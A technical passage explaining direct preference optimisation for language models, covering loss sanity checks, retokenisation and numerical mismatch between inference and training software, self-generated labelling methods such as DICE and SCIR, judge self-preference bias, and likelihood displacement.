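This kind of selection also undermines Kim and colleagues' reason for making their loss robust only to errors in the preferences. They argue that developers control the prompts and responses, whereas the preferences stay noisy however much data one collects. That is reasonable when the two responses are random draws. But when one judge's scores both select the pair and label it, noise in the scores also affects which responses enter the data, because an overrated response is more likely to be selected.

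The draw likelihood determines how often each kind of pair occurs and therefore how much that kind counts in the average DPO loss, although the draw likelihood itself does not appear in the loss. Some methods weight pairs to change this balance.

### Self-generated and external pairs

Shen and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of external and self-generated response pairs under Mistral-7B-Instruct. The external responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of various language models' answers to prompts. Mistral wrote the self-generated responses. A separate model scored how similar two texts were in meaning.

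| | External | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two responses | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Chosen, total | −361.5 | −107.8 |
| Rejected, total | −461.1 | −110.4 |
| Chosen, per token | −1.140 | −0.268 |
| Rejected, per token | −1.927 | −0.271 |

The per-token figures correspond to a typical token probability of 76% for both self-generated responses, 32% for the external chosen response and 15% for the external rejected one. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that the self-generated responses had around 400 tokens and the external ones roughly 240 to 320, so the self-generated responses were far more probable despite being longer.

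The two self-generated totals differ by 2.6, so the chosen response is about 13 times as probable as the rejected one. This is a small difference over 400 tokens, and a single surprising word could account for it. Both responses are ordinary outputs of the policy, which on average only slightly favours the chosen one, so the label adds information that the policy's probabilities did not contain. For the external pairs, the difference is 99.6, a factor of about $10^{43}$. The policy already strongly favoured the chosen response in these pairs, although it would hardly ever have written either. These are averages, and individual self-generated pairs can have much larger gaps in either direction.

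Self-generated pairs also trained better models. With the same prompts and ranking model, replacing the external responses with the policy's own raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.8% to 23.7%. It also lengthened the average answer from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. Shen and colleagues suspect that the similarity of the paired responses causes the extra length, because a ranking model makes more mistakes on near-identical responses and forcing two very probable responses apart may produce updates that are too large. This is plausible, but the comparison changed both the source of the responses and their similarity, so it can't show which one caused the extra length.

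### Why the first loss is ln 2

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every label likelihood is one half, so the DPO loss on the first batch is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, regardless of the quality of the pairs or the value of $\beta$. The external pairs above, with their gap of 99.6, also start at 0.693 because the reference model has the same gap.

This is a useful test of the code. A different value means the two models are not computing the same thing. Someone may have loaded the wrong checkpoint as the reference, or stored its log-probabilities under an older prompt format. Another common cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, if it is active in the policy but not in the reference model.

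Checking individual pairs is better than checking the batch average, where errors can nearly cancel. If a bug puts half the label likelihoods at 0.62 and the other half at 0.38, the average loss is 0.72, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

For IPO, the first loss in the log shows which convention the code uses. The gap is zero at that point, so the loss in its original form is $(1/(2\beta))^2$, or 25 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the code multiplies the gap by $\beta$, the loss starts at 0.25 with a target of 1/2 and at 1 with a target of 1.

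In later rounds, the test works only if the reference model has been refreshed. Otherwise, the policy has already moved away from the reference by the start of the second round. Losses with extra terms can also start at a different value. For example, the loss that Shen and colleagues propose adds a margin that depends on the reference model's gap, as well as a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response.

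The first loss can be correct even when the code contains errors. Swapping every chosen response with its rejected partner still gives 0.693, as does any mistake that affects the policy and the reference model in the same way, such as a missing end token or a badly formatted prompt.

### Sampling settings

The DPO loss uses the model's unmodified probabilities, but responses are often sampled from a modified distribution. In the example above, suppose that after "The blue whale" the model assigns probability 0.70 to a comma, 0.25 to the end token and 0.05 to a full stop. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the probability of the end token to 0.18. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$, and then rescales them. Applied to the original probabilities, $p = 0.9$ removes the full stop and raises the end token from 0.25 to 0.26. With $p = 0.6$,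 only the comma remains, so the sampler can never produce "The blue whale" as a complete answer, although the model gives it a probability of 0.09.

Raising the probability of the whole response to the power $1/T$ does not give the draw likelihood, because the sampler rescales the probabilities at every token. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) samples at temperature 1 without top-p to compare the sampling and training software directly, since these settings make the two distributions the same in principle. Inference software may record log-probabilities before or after applying temperature and top-p, so anyone who stores them needs to know which.

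### Re-tokenised text and chat templates

A sequence log-probability is computed for a specific sequence of tokens, but the same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways. In the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models, for example, "The" is one token, but so are "T" and "he". The full probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible splits. According to *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), the number of splits grows exponentially with length, so exact summation is impractical at scale. Researchers therefore usually score a single split, which should be the one the model sampled.

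When a system saves responses as text and tokenises them again before training, the tokeniser may split the text differently from the policy, and the trainer then scores the wrong tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens. They sampled 2,048 responses from each of four models in each of three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems, 4.1% of responses changed, or 5.2% with a chat template. In every other case, at most 0.39% did. The changes affected at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting. Usually the tokeniser merged tokens that the model had emitted separately.

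It is less clear whether such small changes matter. In a separate experiment, Dong and Qin deliberately split about one token in 25, which changed a single training update 0.56 times as much as replacing the whole batch of responses. That effect is surprisingly large, but the splitting rate was about 50 times the highest in their audit. They then trained 18 pairs of models on fixed responses, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

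Saving the token IDs with the text removes the problem and adds almost no overhead. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that returns the exact tokens of both the prompt and the response, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* recommends never re-encoding tokens after decoding them.

Chat templates cause larger errors. A template wraps a conversation in markers that show where each turn begins and ends, and every model family has its own. If the trainer uses the wrong template, it computes the likelihood of the response after a prompt that the policy was never given. Even the right template can alter a conversation when software applies it a second time. Dong and Qin constructed six cases, and the text stayed the same in only two. When they rebuilt the text of tool calls, which are a model's requests to another program, it changed in all nine cases.

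The ln 2 test misses a template error that affects both models. A better test compares the trainer's log-probability for each sampled token with the value the inference software recorded when it generated the token. If both use the same weights and the same tokens, with no temperature or top-p adjustment, the values should nearly agree. A large difference at the start of many responses suggests a wrong template.

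### Numerical mismatch

Most developers generate responses with fast inference software such as vLLM and train with a different program, often built on Hugging Face's Transformers library. The two programs perform mathematically the same calculation, but their likelihoods rarely agree exactly because they round numbers at different points and add them in different orders. Rounding in the common 16-bit format BF16 is coarse, since the next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078, and small differences build up through the network's layers.

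Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, measured the gap in log-probability between the two programs for three models, with identical weights in both. On tokens sampled by vLLM, vLLM's log-probability was higher by an average of 0.00038 to 0.00074 per token. Positive and negative differences partly cancel in this average. If the differences are small, this average implies a typical difference of 0.03 to 0.04 per token in either direction.

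Some individual tokens differ far more than the average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences near 1.0. In one example, the inference software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software, with the same weights, gave its highest probability to a colon and a line break.

Uncertain tokens suffer most. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ratio of the training probability to the inference probability is

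$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $p$ is the training probability of the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs in log-odds. They found that the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on how confident the model is. The ratio does depend on it: for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 1.05 when $p = 0.5$ but only 1.001 when $p = 0.99$. They also found much larger extremes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through, and the rest of the calculation then differs too.

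The per-token differences add up over a long response. One of Ke and colleagues' models had a difference of 0.00065 per token. At that rate, the log-likelihood of an 8,000-token response would be about 5 nats lower in the training software, making the response nearly 200 times less likely. Qi and colleagues also found that the mismatch for whole responses grows with length. Switching from BF16 to FP16, a 16-bit format with eight times finer spacing between numbers, reduced this mismatch by a factor of about 24.

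In reinforcement learning, the mismatch can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compares vLLM with a custom inference program that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the run with vLLM began to deteriorate after 280 steps, and its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The run with the custom program reached 0.753. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) eliminates the gap for Qwen3-8B by using matching low-level code in vLLM and the training software.

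A complete match may not be necessary. Ke and colleagues changed only where the training software rounds in the part of the network that encodes each token's position. For Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced the average gap by only 3.4% but prevented the collapse they saw with the default settings, so the average gap is a poor guide to whether a run will collapse.

DPO is probably less affected by this error than the reinforcement-learning methods in these experiments, which assume that the responses come from the distribution the trainer computes. DPO does not use the likelihood with which a response was sampled, and it normally computes the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities with the same software, so most of the error cancels.

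After a reference refresh, the reference model is the model that wrote the responses, so the inference software has already recorded the reference log-probabilities that the loss needs. Reusing them saves two of the four scoring runs per pair but brings back the mismatch between inference and training software. With typical differences of 0.03 to 0.04 per token, independent between tokens, and 400-token responses, the gap between the two log-ratios would be off by about 0.8 to 1.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, this shifts a label likelihood of 0.50 by about 0.02 to 0.03 in either direction. That is tolerable for a dense model, but the error grows with response length and $\beta$, and it could be much worse for a mixture of experts.

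### What closed models reveal

All these calculations assume access to the model's parameters. Researchers can still train on responses from a closed model without this access, because the loss needs the responses' probabilities only under the policy and the reference model. The lack of access matters when they want to study the closed model itself.

Some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for the generated tokens and a few alternatives at each position. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that requesting 20 alternatives works for GPT-4.1 nano. Support is more limited in newer models. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor quotes the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series, which is that log-probabilities are not supported for reasoning models. However, the user who started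 the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got them from both models after switching reasoning off, except when the output had to follow a fixed data format.

Google also introduced log-probabilities on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, but users later found them missing from newer models. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, still received them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from either newer model. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned an error after working until that day. These are users' reports about particular versions, and providers can change the behaviour at any time.

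When an interface returns log-probabilities, a user can add them up to score a response the model has just written. Scoring a response from elsewhere is harder because it would take one request per token, through an interface that can continue a fixed opening, and every token would have to appear among the listed alternatives. The log-ratio and the label likelihood also need a reference model, which the provider would have to make available.

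Sampling is a practical way to estimate a response's likelihood only if the response is very short. A user can ask the same question a thousand times and count how often the model replies "yes", but a response with a log-probability of −107.8 would appear about once in $10^{47}$ samples.

Hidden reasoning adds a difficulty that remains even with full access to the parameters. If a model writes a chain of reasoning $z$ before its answer $y$, the probability of the answer is

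$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z),$$

a sum over every chain of reasoning the model might have written. One run of an open model gives the probability of a particular chain together with its answer, and developers can train on that. The probability of the answer alone they can only estimate, by sampling many chains and averaging the probability of the answer after each.

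## Labelling pairs with the model's own likelihoods

Developers with access to a model's parameters can label response pairs without a judge. They can rank responses by the log-ratio between two versions of the model, which reuses what an earlier DPO run learned from outside labels, or by log-probability under the current policy, which uses no outside labels. Either method takes only one or two scoring runs per response and doesn't require the model to write a verdict.

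### The log-ratio from an earlier DPO run

In the DPO derivation, the reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the model and its reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. After a DPO run, this log-ratio can therefore rank any set of responses to the same prompt. Researchers call the first term the implicit reward.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* builds a training loop, DICE, on this reward. The loop starts from a model already trained once with DPO on externally labelled pairs. In each round, the policy generates 16 responses to every prompt, and DICE scores them by the log-ratio between the policy and the previous round's model. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, with a refreshed reference model.

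An idealised calculation shows what the extra rounds do. Suppose the first run reached its optimum, $\pi_0 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Its implicit reward is then $r$ plus a constant, and a second run that fits this reward exactly gives

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

A third run gives $e^{3r/\beta}$. The first run would have reached the same policies as the second and third if it had used $\beta/2$ or $\beta/3$. The extra rounds add no information about what people prefer, so they help only if the first run stopped too close to the reference model. Real training is less exact, and it may also benefit from pairs that resemble the policy's current outputs.

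Used without correction, the implicit reward strongly favours long responses. In the first round, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each character:

$$\text{score}(y) = \beta\,h_\theta(y) - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $h_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio and $|y|$ is the length in characters. A random search finds the $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference closest to zero. This is cheap because changing $\alpha$ only re-ranks responses that already have scores. A penalty of 0.023 per character reduced the average difference to −21.

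Most of the gain depended on this penalty. Zephyr-7B started with a length-corrected win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. One round of training on purely self-generated pairs raised it to 13.3% without the penalty and 18.9% with it. Doubling the penalty lowered the win rate to 14.4% and cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876.

DICE also mixes in pairs from the original labelled dataset to keep errors in the implicit reward from reinforcing themselves. An equal mix of original and self-generated pairs scored 19.0% after one round, hardly better than self-generated pairs alone, but it was the best of five proportions in the full two-round experiment. The table shows length-corrected win rates after two rounds.

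| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original pairs, with reference refresh | 4.6% | 22.5% |
| Pairs labelled by prompting the model to grade | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

The researchers chose $\beta$ for each method by its AlpacaEval 2 score, which somewhat inflates the results of all the trained models. The DICE pairs also worked well with other losses. One round of IPO trained on them reached 18.5%, compared with 14.8% on the original pairs.

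The labels were fairly good. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A reward model trained on the same preference data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed 65.6% of the time. With 500 pairs, the implicit reward's lead over the second reward model could be due to chance. DICE stopped improving after three rounds, and a poor first DPO run can make the procedure collapse.

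### Training the judge and the log-ratio to agree

A model that grades responses when prompted and has also been through DPO can label pairs with either its grades or its log-ratio. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two while training Mistral-7B with the self-grading recipe. They disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. This was probably mainly because of the prompted judge, which was right only about half the time on the RewardBench test set. Random labels would disagree with any other source of labels on about half the pairs.

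Their remedy, SCIR, labels pairs during training instead of before it. Let $P$ be the label likelihood that the log-ratios imply for the first response winning. Let $Q$ be the probability that the prompted judge names that response, averaged over two prompt wordings and both orders of presentation. At each step, the DPO loss applies only to pairs on which $P$ and $Q$ favour the same response. A second loss pulls the two probabilities together. When $P$ gives either response more than 0.7, this loss holds $P$ fixed and adds

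$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q) = -Q\log P - (1-Q)\log(1-P),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It does the same with the roles reversed when $Q$ is confident. The right-hand side is smallest when $Q$ is 0 or 1, so the loss pushes the judge past agreement towards certainty. If $P = 0.7$, the best value of $Q$ is 1.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B after three rounds of 4,000 prompts each.

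| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 before | After | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7% | 10.7% | 24% |
| Log-ratio | 10.7% | 14.2% | 46% |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% | 37% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 24.9% | 104% |

These win rates are length-corrected, but a doubling in length still makes them harder to compare. The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct are easier to interpret. SCIR raised its win rate from 22.1% to 35.0% while answers grew by 37%, whereas with the prompted judge the win rate barely changed and answers grew by 85%. SCIR used a length penalty from the second round for Mistral, but only in the third round for the other model.

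On RewardBench, labels on which the two signals agreed were more accurate than either signal alone, even though signals from one network could agree because they share a mistake. This held even in models trained without the consistency loss. It is less clear which part of SCIR matters most, because Zhou and colleagues removed components only in the third round, starting from a model that full SCIR had already brought to 18.5%. Every reduced version still reached at least 22.4%.

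### Log-probability as the reward

Raw log-probability needs no earlier preference training. The reward for a response is simply $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round. If $\pi_t$ is also the reference model, the formula for the optimum of the KL-regularised objective gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

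An exact update therefore raises every response's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, it squares the probabilities:

| Response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The updates never change the order of the answers' probabilities. If B is the correct answer, accuracy falls from 30% to 2% in three rounds. After $T$ rounds, the total exponent on the original probabilities is $(1+1/\beta)^T$, which is 8 for $T = 3$ and $\beta = 1$. Keeping the original model as the reference would give an exponent of only 4. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the first update alone raises the probability of A to 0.996.

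To approximate this update, the policy samples two responses to each prompt, and training minimises

$$\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_1) - h_\theta(y_2)] - [\log\pi_t(y_1 \mid x) - \log\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)]\big)^2,$$

where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio, as before. This regression uses the size of the difference in log-probability. A chosen/rejected label would keep only its sign, so a pair with nearly equal probabilities would count as a clear win.

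Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of training sharpening. It cannot add information, but it can make information the model already has easier to use. Scoring a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be computationally intractable. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, can miss it. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4. X has two equally likely continuations, so each complete response has probability 0.3. Y has only one, so that response has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with X and therefore misses the most probable response, which starts with Y. Once sharpening has raised that response's probability above one half, greedy decoding must find it, because each of its tokens then has a probability above one half given the tokens before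 it.

Sampling finds the most probable response $y^*$ to a prompt $x$ after $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$ draws on average. For a 100-token response, this is about three draws if each token has probability 0.99, but about 38,000 if each has probability 0.9. Huang and colleagues call the average of $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$ over prompts the coverage coefficient. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed by any method that learns only by sampling and scoring responses is roughly proportional to this coefficient. Methods that deliberately explore can need fewer samples when the set of possible models has a suitable structure.

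### A guarantee for repeated rounds

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend this analysis from one update to many. Their setting is the regression above, with $n$ new pairs and a reference refresh in every round. They rename the coverage coefficient the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^* \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*$ is the most likely response under $\pi_t$. In the three-response example, it falls from 2 to 1.52 and then 1.16. Its minimum is 1, for a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt.

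Their lower bound concerns a single update. For some difficult starting model and set of available policies $\Pi$, the new policy gives its favourite response a probability of at most one half on a share of prompts no smaller than about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors in $n$ and $\kappa_0$. The difficult case consists mostly of uninformative prompts, plus a few on which one response is only slightly more likely than many others. It shows what can go wrong, which may be far from what happens with a typical model. There is also a problem with the definition of failure. A procedure that ignored the data and always returned one fixed response would give its own favourite a probability of 1, so it would never fail. The corresponding result from Huang and colleagues avoids this by asking about the starting model's favourite.

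For $T$ rounds, Fu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and again ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\right], \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the final policy is still not concentrated on one response. The proof makes these assumptions:

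- The available policies include the exact optimum of each update.
- The most likely response has probability at least $c$, for every prompt and in every round.
- Its log-probability exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma$, again for every prompt and round.
- $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, each round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model.

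The theorem supports this much less than it first appears to. The minimum $c$ covers the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the second term can never be larger than the first. Additional rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. A poor starting model also makes $c$ small, which enlarges the first term, and that term does not shrink with more rounds. Even if $\gamma\delta$ equals 1, the bound rules out nothing unless $n$ exceeds $1/c$, because a share of prompts is never above 1. For a response with a probability of 0.9 per token, this requires about 38,000 pairs per round at 100 tokens and about $2 \times 10^{18}$ at 400 tokens. The appendix makes an even stronger assumption, that every possible response has a probability of at least $c$, although the argument uses it only for the most likely one.

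The paper also uses $\beta$ in two opposite senses. Its objective multiplies the KL divergence by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. Its loss and appendix use the convention followed here, in which a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. The condition on $\beta$ makes sense only in the second convention. With 10,000 pairs, the condition requires a $\beta$ of about 0.01, for which the exact update raises probabilities to the power 101. A single round would then put nearly all the probability on one response, unless the most likely responses had almost equal probabilities.

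The theorem establishes that the policy becomes confident, but it includes no measure of quality. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time satisfies it. Whether this kind of training improves a model therefore depends on whether its most probable answers tend to be correct.

### When probable answers are correct

Huang and colleagues took up to 50 samples per prompt from models including Phi-3, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 on mathematics, logic and multiple-choice science questions, and kept the sample with the highest log-probability. This beat an ordinary random sample for every combination of model and task. The gains over greedy decoding were less consistent, as every model improved on at least one task, but not on all of them. Correct responses also tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination they examined.

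Some of the benefit remained after training. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on its most probable responses raised its accuracy relative to the original model's greedy answers by 19% on the MATH benchmark, 12% on a logic test and 2% on school mathematics. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

Taking more samples sometimes made the results worse. For Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers attribute this to a weak model whose probabilities were only weakly related to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the most probable responses were too short to work through the problem. Raw log-probability thus favours short responses, while the uncorrected log-ratio in DICE favours long ones. Dividing the log-probability by length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally gave larger gains.

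The dependence on the starting model becomes clearer with longer training. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with several rewards that a model can compute without being given the correct answers. Some measured the model's confidence, and others rewarded agreement with the majority of its samples. Performance rose and then fell with every method. When it began to fall depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness, and adjusting the training procedure did little to prevent the decline.

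Training on a small dataset of a few problems from one domain, however, did not cause collapse, even when the model initially favoured the wrong answer to all of them. He and colleagues therefore suggest using these rewards for brief training on the problems at hand. They also suggest using the number of steps before collapse to estimate, with little compute, how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

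### Judges and probable text

Using a prompted judge instead of log-probability to label pairs may not remove the influence of log-probability, because language models often prefer text to which they assign high probability. Studies of this preference usually measure perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model and human verdicts on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations with human votes. They grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Four of the six open models in the main test favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama models in a follow-up. For the first four, it made little difference whether they had written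 the response themselves. GPT-4 showed the strongest preference for its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to test whether perplexity explains this.

The preference also extends to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgements from four open model families, with no model judging its own output. Responses received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. Same-family judges also assigned them about twice the probability per token. Controlling for these likelihoods reduced the family effect by 61%. This is consistent with judges rewarding probable text, but the correlation cannot show that probability caused the preference.

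Other evidence suggests that perplexity is only part of the explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own outputs even among texts with similarly low perplexity. The effect was large on a coding benchmark and very small on a medical one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing only the stated author of a text changed its score, which perplexity cannot explain. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judging across languages, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4.

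The bias may also be weaker when a policy grades its own samples. Most of these studies compare text from different models, which can differ greatly in probability. Shen and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in self-generated Mistral pairs were, on average, almost equally predictable, which leaves a judge little difference in probability to respond to.

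## Training on a pair and checking what happens to both likelihoods

Once a pair has a label and its four log-probabilities, the trainer can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect it. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues give the DPO gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1-p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

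where $p$ is the label likelihood. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with the same weight, $\beta(1-p)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.05 when $p$ is one half and 0.01 when $p$ reaches 0.9. It is close to 0.1 when the model strongly favours the wrong response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The reference model affects only the weight, since its log-probabilities stay fixed. IPO has the same bracket with a different weight, which changes sign if the gap overshoots its target.

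The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of 1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss as −20 and −25. In the second case, the chosen response is about 500 million times less likely than under the reference model. Wills and colleagues prove that a DPO loss close to the theoretical minimum guarantees near-optimal accuracy at raising preferred responses relative to their alternatives, but they point out that both responses may still lose probability. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the chosen response while the loss improves.

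### Independent responses

Displacement cannot happen if every response has its own adjustable score, or logit, $z_y$, with $\pi(y) = e^{z_y}/\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}$. The sum in the denominator cancels when the loss takes the difference between the two log-probabilities. A training step therefore raises the chosen logit by some amount $g$, lowers the rejected one by $g$ and leaves the others alone. The logarithm of the sum changes by about $g(\pi(w) - \pi(l))$, so to first order

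$$\Delta\log\pi(w) = g\,\big(1 - \pi(w) + \pi(l)\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(l) = -g\,\big(1 + \pi(w) - \pi(l)\big).$$

The chosen response's log-probability always rises, because $\pi(w)$ is less than 1. If the chosen and rejected responses have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and $g = 0.1$, the chosen log-probability rises by 0.08 and the rejected one falls by 0.12. For full-length responses, whose probabilities are tiny, the changes are almost exactly $g$ and $-g$. Large steps also raise the chosen log-probability, because they multiply the numerator of the chosen response's probability by $e^g$ and the denominator by less.

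Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a related theorem for responses that appear in several pairs. A small gradient step raises a response's probability if its true win rate against its opponents in the data is higher than the win rate the model implies, and lowers it if the true win rate is lower. For example, a response that wins 75% of its comparisons gains probability if the model implies 60% but loses probability if the model implies 90%, so even a good response can become less likely.

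However, sampled responses usually appear in only one pair. A chosen response then has an observed win rate of 100%, which is always above the model's estimate, so the version of the theorem for finite datasets predicts that the likelihood of every chosen response will rise. This happened when the researchers took one training step on a single pair, but when they took a step on a whole dataset, the likelihoods of many chosen responses fell. The theorem's formula includes only the effect of a response's own gradient. Kim, Bai and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the effects of training on other responses with related meanings, which the formula omits.

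### Shared parameters

A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. To see how this causes displacement, suppose that there are three possible responses to a dangerous request and that training can change only one parameter, $\theta$. This parameter multiplies a feature measuring how strongly a response refuses. The judge prefers a polite refusal to a blunt one. The blunt refusal has more of the feature, so training widens the gap by lowering $\theta$:

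| Response | Feature | Start | $\theta$ lower by 0.5 | $\theta$ lower by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Compliance | 0 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The polite refusal goes from 6 to 16 times as likely as the blunt one, so the loss improves throughout. But the model now complies more often than it refuses, even though the compliant response never appeared in the data.

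Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give the general condition. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. For a small step,

$$\Delta\log\pi(w) \approx C\,\big(\|a\|^2 - a\cdot b\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(l) \approx C\,\big(a\cdot b - \|b\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is the step size times the weight $\beta(1-p)$. The chosen response falls when $a \cdot b$ exceeds $\|a\|^2$. In the example, each gradient is the response's feature minus the average feature of 0.8, so $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.2$. Their product is 0.24, well above $a^2 = 0.04$.

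If $a \cdot b$ exceeds $\|b\|^2$ instead, both likelihoods rise, which is a problem when the rejected response is dangerous. The product cannot exceed both $\|a\|^2$ and $\|b\|^2$, so at least one likelihood always moves in the intended direction. Yuan and colleagues saw both joint rises and joint falls when training on summaries of Reddit posts. The rejected response often had the larger gradient, which makes joint falls more likely. In their synthetic settings, the product grew with the number of similar tokens in the two responses.

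### From single tokens to refusals

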